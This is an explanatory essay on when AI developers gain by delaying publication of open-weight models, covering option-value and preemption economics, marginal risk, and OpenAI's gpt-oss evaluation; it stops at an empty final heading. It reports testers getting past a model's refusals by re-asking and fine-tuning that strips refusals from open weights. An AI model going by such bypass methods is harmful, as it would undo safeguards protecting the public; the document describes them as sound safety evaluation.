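# Rival releases and the value of waiting before publishing AI model weights

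## Why a developer might wait before publishing weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Moonshot's launch notice, *Kimi K3开放日*. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, as Hedlin points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), while the best American models remain closed. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access to the models on their own servers.

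A developer that has finished training a model can publish the weights immediately or wait until it knows more about what people could do with them. Waiting is appealing if the model might be dangerous, but it also has drawbacks, which grow if somebody else is about to publish an equally good model. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about canals, forests and factories.

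### Why publication is irreversible

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could do this because the models ran on servers it controlled, but a developer cannot switch off weights that other people have already copied.

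A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up more than the ability to switch it off. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists other controls that are "lost permanently": monitoring use, screening requests automatically, banning users, and repairing safeguards as people find holes in them. The effects of training a model to refuse harmful requests remain in the weights, but whoever holds the weights can often undo them easily. AISI's testers didn't even need to do that with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. It occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

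The cost of hardware limits who can use published weights and how soon, but it does not give the developer back any control over them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least $200,000 worth of processors.

A developer that withholds its weights today can still publish them next month, but it cannot reverse a decision to publish once the weights are out.

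### What a developer can do while it waits

The most obvious use of the waiting time is testing. The developer, or an outside body such as AISI, tries to find out what malicious users could do with the model and how well its safeguards withstand tampering.

Meanwhile, the developer can offer hosted access, letting people use the model through its own servers. This brings in revenue and shows how people use the model, and the developer can still withdraw it. But hosted access is a poor substitute for some users. The benefits of open weights that AISI describes include private hosting with no data going back to the provider, adaptation to special tasks, a stable base that no provider can alter or retire, and kinds of safety research that need the weights themselves. People who want those things are among those harmed by each month of delay.

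A developer can also give the model early to selected partners, typically the people who defend software and networks, and publish the weights afterwards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) sets out, in a mathematical model of release decisions, when this gives defenders a head start, meaning a period in which they have a capability that attackers still lack. The partners must finish deploying their protection before the scheduled publication date and before sophisticated attackers obtain an equivalent model some other way. If partners need eight months to fix their systems and early access lasts six, they get no head start.

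Staged release combines these steps over time, and the best-known example is OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2. Moonshot used a very short version of it with Kimi K3. The company introduced the model as a subscription service on 17 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). It met that deadline, according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026). AISI had planned its own tests of Kimi K3 for after the weights were out, too late for the results to affect the decision to publish.

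### The option value of waiting

The theory of such decisions began with land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, considered choices that destroy something irreplaceable while its future value is still unknown. They showed that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits is biased towards going ahead, because it leaves out the value of what one might learn by waiting. This omitted value, called the option value of waiting, is the expected gain from keeping an irreversible decision open until more is known, compared with deciding now.

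Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in its barest form. There are two periods. In the first, an owner either develops a tract of land or preserves it. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves both choices open for the second period. Write B(develop) and B(preserve) for the second-period benefits, which are uncertain now and become known when the second period starts. An owner who waits for the news and then picks the better course expects E[max(B(develop), B(preserve))], where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. An owner who fixes the second-period plan today can only pick the course that looks better on average, which yields max(E[B(develop)], E[B(preserve)]). The option value is the first quantity minus the second:

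E[max(B(develop), B(preserve))] − max(E[B(develop)], E[B(preserve)])

This difference is never negative, because choosing after the news arrives cannot do worse than choosing before it, on average. It is zero when no possible news would change the choice.

The OECD's chapter *Quasi-option value*, which takes its title from environmental economists' term for the value of waiting, explains that waiting has this value only if there is uncertainty, the decision is irreversible and the delay offers a chance to learn. The last condition is the easiest to forget. A developer that withholds its weights for a year without running an informative test gains nothing from the delay, however dangerous the model may be.

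Economists found the same structure in business investment decisions. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or to $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth $300 on average, so the textbook rule is to build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The freedom to wait is worth the difference, $86, and a firm that builds today gives it up. If the factory cost less than $642, however, the firm should build at once, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the protection against a fall in price.

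*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) opens with the example of a canal through the Everglades, which would do irreparable damage if built but not if deferred. In the paper's model, a project's value changes randomly and continuously, so there is no single moment when the uncertainty is resolved. Under reasonable assumptions, the best policy is to wait until benefits are about twice the cost, a result that also appears in the published article (McDonald and Siegel, 1986). The standard book on the subject, Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), describes the benefit of waiting as better "(but never complete)" information. Fisher later showed that the environmental and business versions of the problem are formally equivalent.

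Still, the option value may not be large. The OECD chapter describes a study by Bulte and colleagues of tropical forest in Costa Rica, in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the theory applies to weights. A developer believes its new model is dangerous with probability 0.2. Publishing the weights has a payoff of +30 if the model is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. If the developer waits one period, a test will reveal whether the model is dangerous. A payoff received one period later is worth 0.95 times as much as the same payoff now (the discount factor).

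| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 | 4 |
| Wait, test, publish only if safe | 0.95 × 0.8 × 30 | 22.8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, publish anyway | 0.95 × 4 | 3.8 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |

Publishing now has an expected value of 4, so a developer choosing only between publishing now and never publishing would publish. Waiting for the test has an expected value of 22.8, so the option value of waiting is 18.8. The test removes an expected loss of 20 from the disaster, worth 19 after discounting, while the delay reduces the value of publishing by only 0.2.

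The case for waiting does not depend much on the exact numbers. If the other figures stay the same, waiting is better than publishing immediately whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 1.5 per cent. Publishing immediately has a positive expected value until that probability reaches 23 per cent, so between those two figures a developer following the now-or-never rule would publish even though waiting would be better.

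The test also does not have to be perfect, which matters because Dixit and Pindyck caution about incomplete information. If it catches only half of dangerous models but never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 0.95 × (24 − 10) = 13.3, still more than three times the value of publishing now.

The example relies on two questionable assumptions. One is that the developer gains the knowledge whether or not it publishes. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and note that Arrow and Fisher's original argument relied on it. Laboratory tests fit this assumption, but some facts about a model may emerge only when thousands of outsiders work with its weights, and waiting will not reveal those.

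The other assumption is that nothing happens during the delay, so a developer who waits can still get the full reward of 30. Pindyck counted the entry of other firms among the costs of delay, and McDonald and Siegel described an "unprotected innovator" whose product can suddenly become worthless because a rival brings out a better or cheaper one. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (2010), a survey of such models by Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, concludes that an expected rival is a reason to invest earlier.

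### How comparable weights can appear

The event for an AI developer to worry about is the appearance of comparable weights, meaning downloadable weights from another source that do the job in question about as well as the withheld model. These can become available in several ways.

- A rival can publish its own model. Competitors from Moonshot to DeepSeek do this regularly, and their timetable owes nothing to the developer's tests.
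- Outsiders can replicate the model independently, by training one of similar ability from published methods and their own data.
- They can distil it, which means training a new model on the answers of the old one. For this they need no access to the weights, only to the hosted service.
- The weights can leak, through theft or through a partner who received them early.

The developer has some influence over the last two routes, distillation and leaks. But hosted access and early copies for partners, the main things it can offer while it waits, also make both possible. Better security and limits on use can slow them. The developer can do very little on its own about a rival's release.

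Comparable weights can appear soon even if each route to them is slow, because there are several routes. Commey gives each route a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens now if it has not happened yet. If the rates are constant and the routes independent, the total rate is their sum. For example, if each of four routes would take four years on average on its own, together they would produce comparable weights after one year on average, with a chance of about 22 per cent in the first three months. Independence is a simplification that would fail if several rivals adopted a new training technique at once.

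Whether two models are comparable depends on the task. Commey gives the example of a substitute that is good enough for finding software vulnerabilities but useless for carrying out an intrusion unaided. In AISI's measurements, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on short, self-contained hacking tasks but only reached the level of the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. A rival's release may therefore remove one reason for withholding a model but not another.

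### The developer's reward and the effect on society

The worked example did not specify who receives the 30 and who suffers the 100. Arrow and Fisher were considering society as a whole, while Pindyck was considering a firm's profits. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the answer can differ considerably.

Commey separates the laboratory's interests from society's. A private laboratory maximises its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ (the Greek letter chi) is the share of the harm that the laboratory bears, for instance through lawsuits or lost reputation. Society counts all the harm, all the benefits to users, and a further one-time loss because nobody can recall copied weights.

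Suppose the developer receives the whole 30 if the model is safe, but bears only the share χ of the 100 in harm if it is dangerous. Publishing now is then worth 24 − 20χ to the developer, and waiting is still worth 22.8. With χ at 0.1, the option value shrinks from 18.8 to 0.8. If χ is below 0.06, the option value is negative and the developer does best to publish untested weights at once, although waiting is still worth 18.8 more to society. A developer that escapes most of the harm therefore has little reason to wait, even without rivals.

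A company with a profitable hosted service may also withhold a harmless model for longer than society would like, because researchers and small firms benefit from open weights in ways that earn the company nothing.

A rival's release affects the developer and society differently. Much of a developer's reward for publishing comes from adoption. According to Krywko, Moonshot would give away its best model because other organisations could run it on their own machines, which would spread it well beyond Moonshot's overloaded servers and help it compete with closed American systems. If another company publishes comparable weights first, the developer loses many of those users. Society still gets most of the benefit from the other company's model. If weights of that ability are dangerous, society also gets the harm, whatever the first developer decides afterwards. A rival can therefore make waiting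 a bad choice for the developer but not for everyone else, or the reverse.

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much waiting is worth when rivals may publish. Some think waiting has no value once a rival is close to publishing. Others think one more release adds little harm, so waiting achieves little. Against both views, some argue that waiting is still worthwhile when rivals publish first, and others argue that it is possible to get rivals to wait too.

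## The view that an approaching rival destroys the value of waiting

People who hold this view accept that waiting has value when nobody else can publish, but they doubt that much of that value remains when another company is about to publish. If a developer spends six months testing its model and finds no problems, few people may still want the weights by then.

That risk gives the developer a reason to publish earlier than it would without a rival. Economists call publishing early for this reason preemption. The first party to publish is the leader, and the one that publishes later is the follower. The first-mover advantage is the part of the reward that the leader gets and the follower loses. The larger this advantage, the more a developer risks by waiting.

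### A rival that arrives at random

Suppose that publishing its weights would bring a developer benefits worth V, mostly through adoption, at a fixed cost I. The cost covers whatever the developer permanently gives up, such as subscriptions to its hosted service, and its share of the expected harm. V changes randomly as the developer learns about the model and its market. McDonald and Siegel solved the problem of when to act for a firm whose opportunity nobody could take away. Suppose now that a rival publishes comparable weights with hazard rate h per year, and that the developer's own release would be worthless after that.

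Write F(V) for the value of being free to publish later. It depends on the interest rate r and on the volatility σ, which measures how widely V swings in a year. It also depends on the payout rate δ, the yearly benefit of having the weights out, as a share of V, which a waiting developer misses. While the developer waits, F must satisfy

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ = (r + h)F

The left side is the average growth in F as V moves. The right side is the interest the developer could have earned on F, plus the expected loss to the rival. Since h appears only in the sum r + h, a developer that fears a rival should treat its unused option as if the interest rate were higher by h. *Competitive Real Options under Private Information* (Gorno and Iachan, 2019) found the same equivalence for firms racing to release a new product. The adjustment ends at publication, because a rival can no longer preempt the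 release.

The solution has the form F = A × V^b, where A is a constant and b is the positive root of ½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b = r + h. At the best moment to publish, the option is worth exactly what publishing yields, so F = V − I. The two values must also be rising at the same rate, so F′ = 1, or the developer could gain by moving slightly earlier or later. Together these conditions give the publication trigger, the level of V at which the developer should stop waiting:

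V* = b/(b − 1) × I

With r and δ at 5 per cent and σ at 40 per cent, the equation for b becomes 0.08b(b − 1) = 0.05 + h.

| Average time until a rival publishes | h per year | b | Trigger, as a multiple of cost | Value of waiting when V = I, as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 1.44 | 3.3 | 41% |
| Four years | 0.25 | 2.50 | 1.7 | 19% |
| One year | 1 | 4.16 | 1.3 | 10% |
| Six months | 2 | 5.59 | 1.2 | 7% |

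Without a rival, the developer should wait until the benefits are 3.3 times the cost. If it expects a rival in a year on average, 1.3 times is enough. The last column shows the value of waiting when publishing now would just break even. A rival expected in a year reduces that value by three-quarters. Because the hazard rates of separate routes add up, a developer can lose most of the value of waiting even when no single competitor looks close.

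The trigger always stays above 1, though. With a rival expected in six months, the developer should still require a margin of about 20 per cent, so a rival that arrives at a random time reduces the value of waiting but doesn't eliminate it. The table also overstates the reduction if a follower would keep some of its users, because the rival's arrival would then eliminate only part of F.

A bigger weakness is that the model takes h as given. As Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues point out, models of this kind do not explain what drives competitors to enter, and real competitors choose their dates with each other in mind. When Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July 2026, a competitor could have planned to publish on the 26th. If Moonshot had expected that, it could have published on the 25th.

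### A rival that reacts

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole worked out in 1985 where this undercutting stops. In their model, firms decide when to adopt a new technology. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) sets out a simple version with two firms. Adoption gets cheaper over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. A firm earns a profit of π(1) a year while it alone has the technology, and each firm earns a smaller profit, π(2), once both have it. Nothing is uncertain, so the firms want to wait only because the cost is falling, much as a developer might wait because its safeguards are improving.

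The argument runs backwards from the follower. Once the leader has adopted, the follower has nobody left to fear. It waits until a date T, when the saving from a further delay no longer covers the profit it is missing. A leader that adopts at an earlier date t therefore earns π(1) from t until T and π(2) from then on. With c(t) for the cost of adopting at t, and all sums discounted to the start, the two payoffs are:

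- Leader: L(t) = π(1) × (discounted time from t to T) + π(2) × (discounted time after T) − c(t)
- Follower: F = π(2) × (discounted time after T) − c(T)

The follower's payoff is the same no matter when the leader moves. If the leader moves very early, its payoff is far below the follower's because adoption is extremely expensive then. As the leader waits longer, its payoff rises above the follower's and reaches a peak.

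Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler draw the curves for yearly profits of 440 for a firm that has adopted alone and 300 each once both have, an interest rate of 10 per cent, and a cost that starts at 20,000 and falls by about 21 per cent a year. On these figures, a firm sure of going first would adopt after 11.4 years and earn 611. Its rival would follow after 13.0 years and earn 577. The rival would rather earn 611, so it plans to adopt slightly before year 11.4, and the other firm responds by planning to adopt earlier still. The planned date stops moving forward at year 10.1, because before then a firm earns more by following than by leading.

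Year 10.1 is the preemption time, the earliest date at which leading is worth as much as following. One firm adopts then, and the other still waits until year 13.0. Both earn 577, because the leader loses its whole advantage by adopting too early. Economists call this rent equalisation.

### Adding uncertainty

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the race destroys the gain from waiting for a lower cost. In the 1990s, beginning with Frank Smets in 1991, economists studied how a race affects the gain from waiting for information. In his approach, demand moves randomly, and firms base their timing on its level rather than on the date, racing to invest when it gets high enough.

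Steg (2018), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, writes that preemption "eliminates" the option value of waiting for sufficiently good conditions. Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty: Merging Real Options with Game Theory*, write only that competition "partly erodes" it. The weaker wording fits their example, in which two identical firms can each enter a new market at a cost of 100, and the price drops by a third when the second firm enters. A firm that was sure of going first would wait until demand reached 8.2 on the model's scale. The threat of preemption brings the first entry forward to 6.3, where leading and following are both worth about 16, and the follower waits for 12.3. The leader would break even at about 5.2, so preemption removes roughly two-thirds of the margin above break-even that a firm sure of going first would wait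 for.

The leader remains somewhat cautious because being the follower is still worth something. If the follower gets nothing, two identical firms that know everything about each other will keep trying to release before the other, until releasing first only breaks even. In that case, an approaching rival does destroy the entire value of waiting.

Huisman, Kort and colleagues also describe how both firms can invest together by mistake. Suppose demand is already at 8 when the opportunity to invest arises. Leading is worth 39 to a firm, but if both invest at once, each gets only 14, less than the 28 it would have earned by following. If the firms cannot coordinate, each decides at random whether to invest, and both do so at once about 28 per cent of the time. AI developers could easily be in this position, since a newly trained model may be worth publishing on the day it is finished.

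Property developers face a similar problem. Grenadier (1996), in *The Strategic Exercise of Options*, used a preemption model to explain why some property markets have sudden bursts of building, sometimes while demand and prices are falling. Steg later found that Grenadier and others had not fully checked that waiting was optimal in parts of their models, and supplied the missing arguments.

### Rivals that nobody can see

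These models assume that each firm knows exactly how its rival is placed, which AI developers usually do not. Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999), in *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, studied two firms that each know their own cost of investing but only the range of costs the other might have. Whoever invests first takes the whole market. The best trigger, again as a multiple of cost, is

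(b + g)/(b + g − 1)

where b is the root for a firm without rivals. The new term, g, is a hazard rate too, but it measures the chance that the rival will invest as profits rise a little further, and not as time passes. When g is zero, the firm can wait as long as a lone firm would. When g is very large, it should invest as soon as it breaks even.

With an interest rate of 2.5 per cent and volatility of 10 per cent, a lone firm waits until the project is worth 1.56 times its cost. With a rival, the multiple falls to 1.30 if the rival's possible costs are widely spread and to 1.04 if they are tightly bunched. Lambrecht and Perraudin also compared the firm's average value under competition with its average value if the two firms could agree to let the one with the lower cost invest at its ideal time. Under competition, the firm keeps 30 per cent of that value when costs are widely spread and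 4 per cent when they are tightly bunched. Firms that know little about each other's costs therefore keep some of the value of waiting, because there is a reasonable chance that the other firm is not ready to invest.

A waiting firm also learns about its rival when the rival does not act. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's model, whenever profits reach a new high and the rival still does not invest, the firm can rule out that the rival's costs are so low that it would already have invested. Gorno and Iachan found a similar effect when each firm sees only its own product improve. A rival close to release would probably have released already, so each month without a release suggests a weaker opponent than the firm had feared.

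Gorno and Iachan also showed that, in a steady equilibrium between two identical firms, the hazard rate cannot exceed half the square of the ratio of average yearly progress to the size of the random swings. If the two are equal, the rate is at most one half, so the average wait for a rival is at least two years. A steady rate of 2, as in the last row of the earlier table, requires average progress at least twice as large as the random swings. A developer that assumes its rivals are always six months away is therefore also assuming that their progress is fairly predictable.

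People do rush, at least in a laboratory. In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) offered volunteers an investment whose value changed at random and which only the first to invest could have. Competition drastically lowered the value at which they invested, and the person with the lowest cost usually invested first. In the working-paper version, Anderson and colleagues reported matching 72 people at random into 600 groups of three. Losers got nothing, so the experiment tested the conditions most favourable to haste.

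### Qi's model of AI releases

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies the preemption game to AI developers. Two firms start work on a model at the same time, and each chooses when to release it. Quality improves with development time t, quickly at first and then more slowly. In Qi's worked case, which sets the speed of improvement to 1, quality is q(t) = 1 − e^(−t), and a perfect model would score 1. A firm's payoff is the quality of its model at release, multiplied by its market share and discounted at rate r. The first firm to release gets a share α of more than half, and the other gets 1 − α.

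A lone firm maximises e^(−rt) × (1 − e^(−t)) and releases at t = ln((1 + r)/r). With r at 0.25 this is 1.61, when the discounted value of the model is 0.535. In a duopoly, Qi finds the preemption time by setting the payoff from leading equal to the payoff from following at 1.61:

α × e^(−rt) × (1 − e^(−t)) = (1 − α) × 0.535

Qi also assumes that a release does harm equal to (1 − q)², so that a hasty release is more harmful.

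| Situation | First release | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Two firms, leader takes 60% | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Two firms, leader takes 80% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.74 |

In Qi's model, a fairly modest first-mover advantage cuts development time by two-thirds, and a large one cuts it by nine-tenths. This shows that rivalry makes firms hurry, but not that it destroys the option value of waiting. Nothing in the model is uncertain, and both firms know from the start how good their AI models will be on every future date. Waiting improves the AI models but reveals nothing new, so its option value is zero with or without a rival. Qi also sketches a version in which quality changes randomly and waiting has an option value, but uses it to examine mandatory delays, not to work out when firms would release.

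Qi also states that in equilibrium both firms release at the preemption time. That does not follow from the equation above, in which the follower waits until 1.61. Suppose the leader's share is 60 per cent. If both firms release at 0.52, they split the market and each gets half of 0.357, or about 0.18. If one firm waited until 1.61 instead, it would get 40 per cent of 0.535, or about 0.21. Since that is more, releasing together cannot be an equilibrium. The correct outcome is Fudenberg and Tirole's, with one release at 0.52 and the other at 1.61. Qi reaches the same pattern when one firm develops faster than the other.

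The correction matters for the view because the follower waits exactly as long as a lone firm would. At least in a race between two developers, the pressure from a rival's approaching release ends once the rival publishes.

It also removes one piece of Qi's evidence. According to Qi, the simultaneous equilibrium predicts clustered releases, and Qi cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models between the 12th and the 24th. Competition may well explain that cluster, but the two-firm model does not predict it.

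Some of Qi's other assumptions fit open weights badly. Qi assumes that the leader's share is the same whether it is a day or a year ahead. Qi also assumes that longer development always makes a model safer, although a more capable model can be more useful to an attacker. The basic analysis is about products that firms sell. An extension adds open release, which earns no direct revenue and which a slower firm chooses to weaken the leader's hold on the market. The prospect of this makes the leader release even sooner. Qi therefore treats open weights mainly as a source of pressure on companies with closed models, and is much less informative about a race between two developers that both intend to publish.

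### The worked example with a rival

The earlier example, in which a developer can publish now or test for one period first, does include uncertainty. If the developer bears 20 per cent of the harm, publishing now is worth 20 to it, counting only its own payoffs. Waiting for the test is still worth more, at 22.8, if no rival publishes in the meantime.

If a rival does publish first, the developer becomes a follower. Suppose its model, if safe, then earns 9 instead of 30. Waiting is worth only 0.95 × 0.8 × 9 = 6.84, which is 15.96 less. Write s for the chance that the rival publishes first. The advantage of waiting over publishing now is

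22.8 − 15.96s − 20 = 2.8 − 15.96s

This reaches zero when s is about 0.18. A developer that sees a one-in-five chance of the rival releasing first will publish an untested model, even though it believes the model has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous. If the rival is a year away on average, s passes 0.18 after about ten weeks, so the developer has no incentive to run a test that takes longer. If the rival is six months away, the limit is about five weeks.

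The case for waiting is weaker still if the rival reacts. Suppose the rival has the same payoffs and is running the same test. If both wait, each has an even chance of publishing first when the tests end, so s is 0.5 and waiting is worth 5.2 less than publishing now. Neither developer will keep waiting, even if it is confident that the other intends to wait.

This is a strong argument, but the figure of 0.18 depends heavily on how little of the harm the developer bears. If it bears half of the harm, publishing now is worth only 14, and waiting remains the better choice until s reaches 0.55. If it bears 86 per cent or more, it should test first even when it is certain to lose the race, assuming that its own release would do the full harm whatever the rival had published. The rival increases what the developer stands to lose by waiting, but it does not make the model safer, and a developer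 that had to pay for most of the damage would still want to know how safe it is. The value of waiting disappears here because a rival is close and other people bear most of the harm.

The result also depends on the follower's payoff of 9. If that payoff were 24, waiting would be worthwhile until s reached 0.61, and if it were above about 26, waiting would always be worthwhile. The size of the first-mover advantage for published weights is an empirical question, but the preemption models assume an answer.

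### Unlike rivals and more than two of them

Most of these results come from models of two similar firms. Robert Novy-Marx's *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* (2007) studied a market with many competing firms that differ from one another, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that firms still demand a significant extra return before giving up the option to wait, and that they turn down some investments that would be profitable immediately.

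Novy-Marx's 2003 draft explains why with an example from property. The owner of an empty city lot is considering building a thirty-storey office tower. The owner of a fifteen-storey apartment block next door could build one too, but would have to demolish the apartments and lose the rent. Although the two are nominally competitors, they are not competing to build this tower, so the owner of the empty lot can wait. Competition can even lengthen the delay, because new buildings go up when demand rises but do not disappear when it falls. This limits price rises more than price falls and gives each owner another reason for caution.

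AI developers differ similarly in how much they give up by publishing their weights. A company with a large subscription business gives up far more than one with few paying customers, so the two are unlikely to be racing for the same date. Moonshot and DeepSeek, however, are much more like the identical firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Novy-Marx's result is also limited because each of his firms is too small to affect the market. None of them can take most of the reward by moving first, whereas an AI developer with a single popular release might.

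Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, questions how long a firm can keep what it gains by moving first. In older models, a firm that builds a lot of capacity early can shut its rival out permanently, but he shows that this result depends on demand that never grows and equipment that never wears out. In a growing market, new opportunities keep arising, and the smaller firm invests to stop the leader from taking the next one. Demand for AI is growing and models go out of date quickly, so a lead won with one release may not last long. However, he does not deny that moving first can be an advantage, especially where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. An open-weight model gains this kind of advantage when developers build tools around it.

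More competitors do not always make firms move sooner. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler add a third firm to Fudenberg and Tirole's game. After the first firm moves, the other two compete for second place. If second place is much better than third, the second firm moves early. The first firm then has the market to itself only briefly, so being first is worth less and firms compete less hard for it.

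The effect can be large enough to delay the first move. With profits of 440 and 300, the first of two firms adopts after 10.1 years. Adding a third firm, with profits of 150 each once all three have adopted, delays the first adoption to about 11.0 years, when two firms adopt at the same time. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues report that Bouis and others found a similar effect under uncertain demand, where the first of three firms invests later than the first of two, but still earlier than a monopolist. This mechanism produces clusters of adoptions, which Qi's two-firm game does not.

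Qi finds that adding a third firm brings the first release forward, from time 0.52 to about 0.21 when the leader's share is 60 per cent. This differs from Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's result because Qi divides the remaining 40 per cent equally among the followers, whatever order they release in, so no firm has a reason to race for second place. In Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's model, firms bunch their moves together when the first and second to move earn similar profits. If being first with open weights is only slightly more profitable than being second, several rivals could leave a developer with more time than a single rival would.

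## The view that one more release adds little harm

Another objection to waiting is that it may not prevent much harm. If attackers can already download a model that does the same job, withholding a second one protects nobody and deprives its would-be users. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what other available models and tools already allow. People who hold this view think marginal risk is usually small, because somebody else has usually published something similar.

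### The argument from marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the idea central to the debate about open weights. They asked "what additional risk is society subject to because of open foundation models", compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. For example, an open language model that repeats what Wikipedia already explains about a pathogen adds no danger.

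In Kapoor and colleagues' method, the analyst first identifies a specific threat and assesses how serious it is without open models and how well people already defend against it. The analyst then estimates what open models add, how easily defences could adapt, and how uncertain the answer is. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had not completed all of these steps.

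When they tried the method themselves, their rating of marginal risk depended on the kind of misuse. They rated it low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They rated it considerable for faked sexual images, because people with no expertise could use an open image model tuned to depict a particular person.

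The low rating was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption has looked much weaker since April 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser (recounted in Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026). Mythos is a closed model, so its abilities do not show that open weights are adding to the danger, but they do make a 2024 rating a poor basis for a release decision today.

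The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used marginal risk as the framework for its 2024 report on open weights. In the report's *Background* chapter, a risk is marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from simpler models and other technology. Future releases must also add to the risk from weights that are already available. This last condition matters most to a developer with a rival. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them, but warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

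Supporters of openness have made stronger versions of this argument. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argued that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages, and that there was little evidence that open models materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), if an open model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible, "its net added risk is minimal".

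Some companies' safety policies consider a model's risk relative to competitors' models, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025). Meta's 2025 policy, for example, treated a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model".

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI used this argument in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b after postponing the release for more safety tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to the "High" danger level in its safety rules. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could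 do in biology.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They acted as an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, after which it almost never refused and was no less capable. For biology, they trained it further with a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which another AI model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

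OpenAI then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. In biology, the fine-tuned model was generally the best of the open models, but usually by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and was slightly better than DeepSeek at correcting protocols. It clearly beat all three rivals only on a new test of troubleshooting real experiments. On four further tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek with a browser. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The model still scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

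OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High capability level. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the weights would add little risk, and OpenAI published them.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But they used small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Some scores were uncertain by several points, about the size of the differences they were trying to measure.

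The baseline also changed during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished its analysis, so those four tests include neither model.

OpenAI considered both the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss and whether the model was dangerous in itself. A developer that only compared its model with others could publish an extremely dangerous one as soon as a rival had done the same.

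### How Thinking Machines Lab judged Inkling

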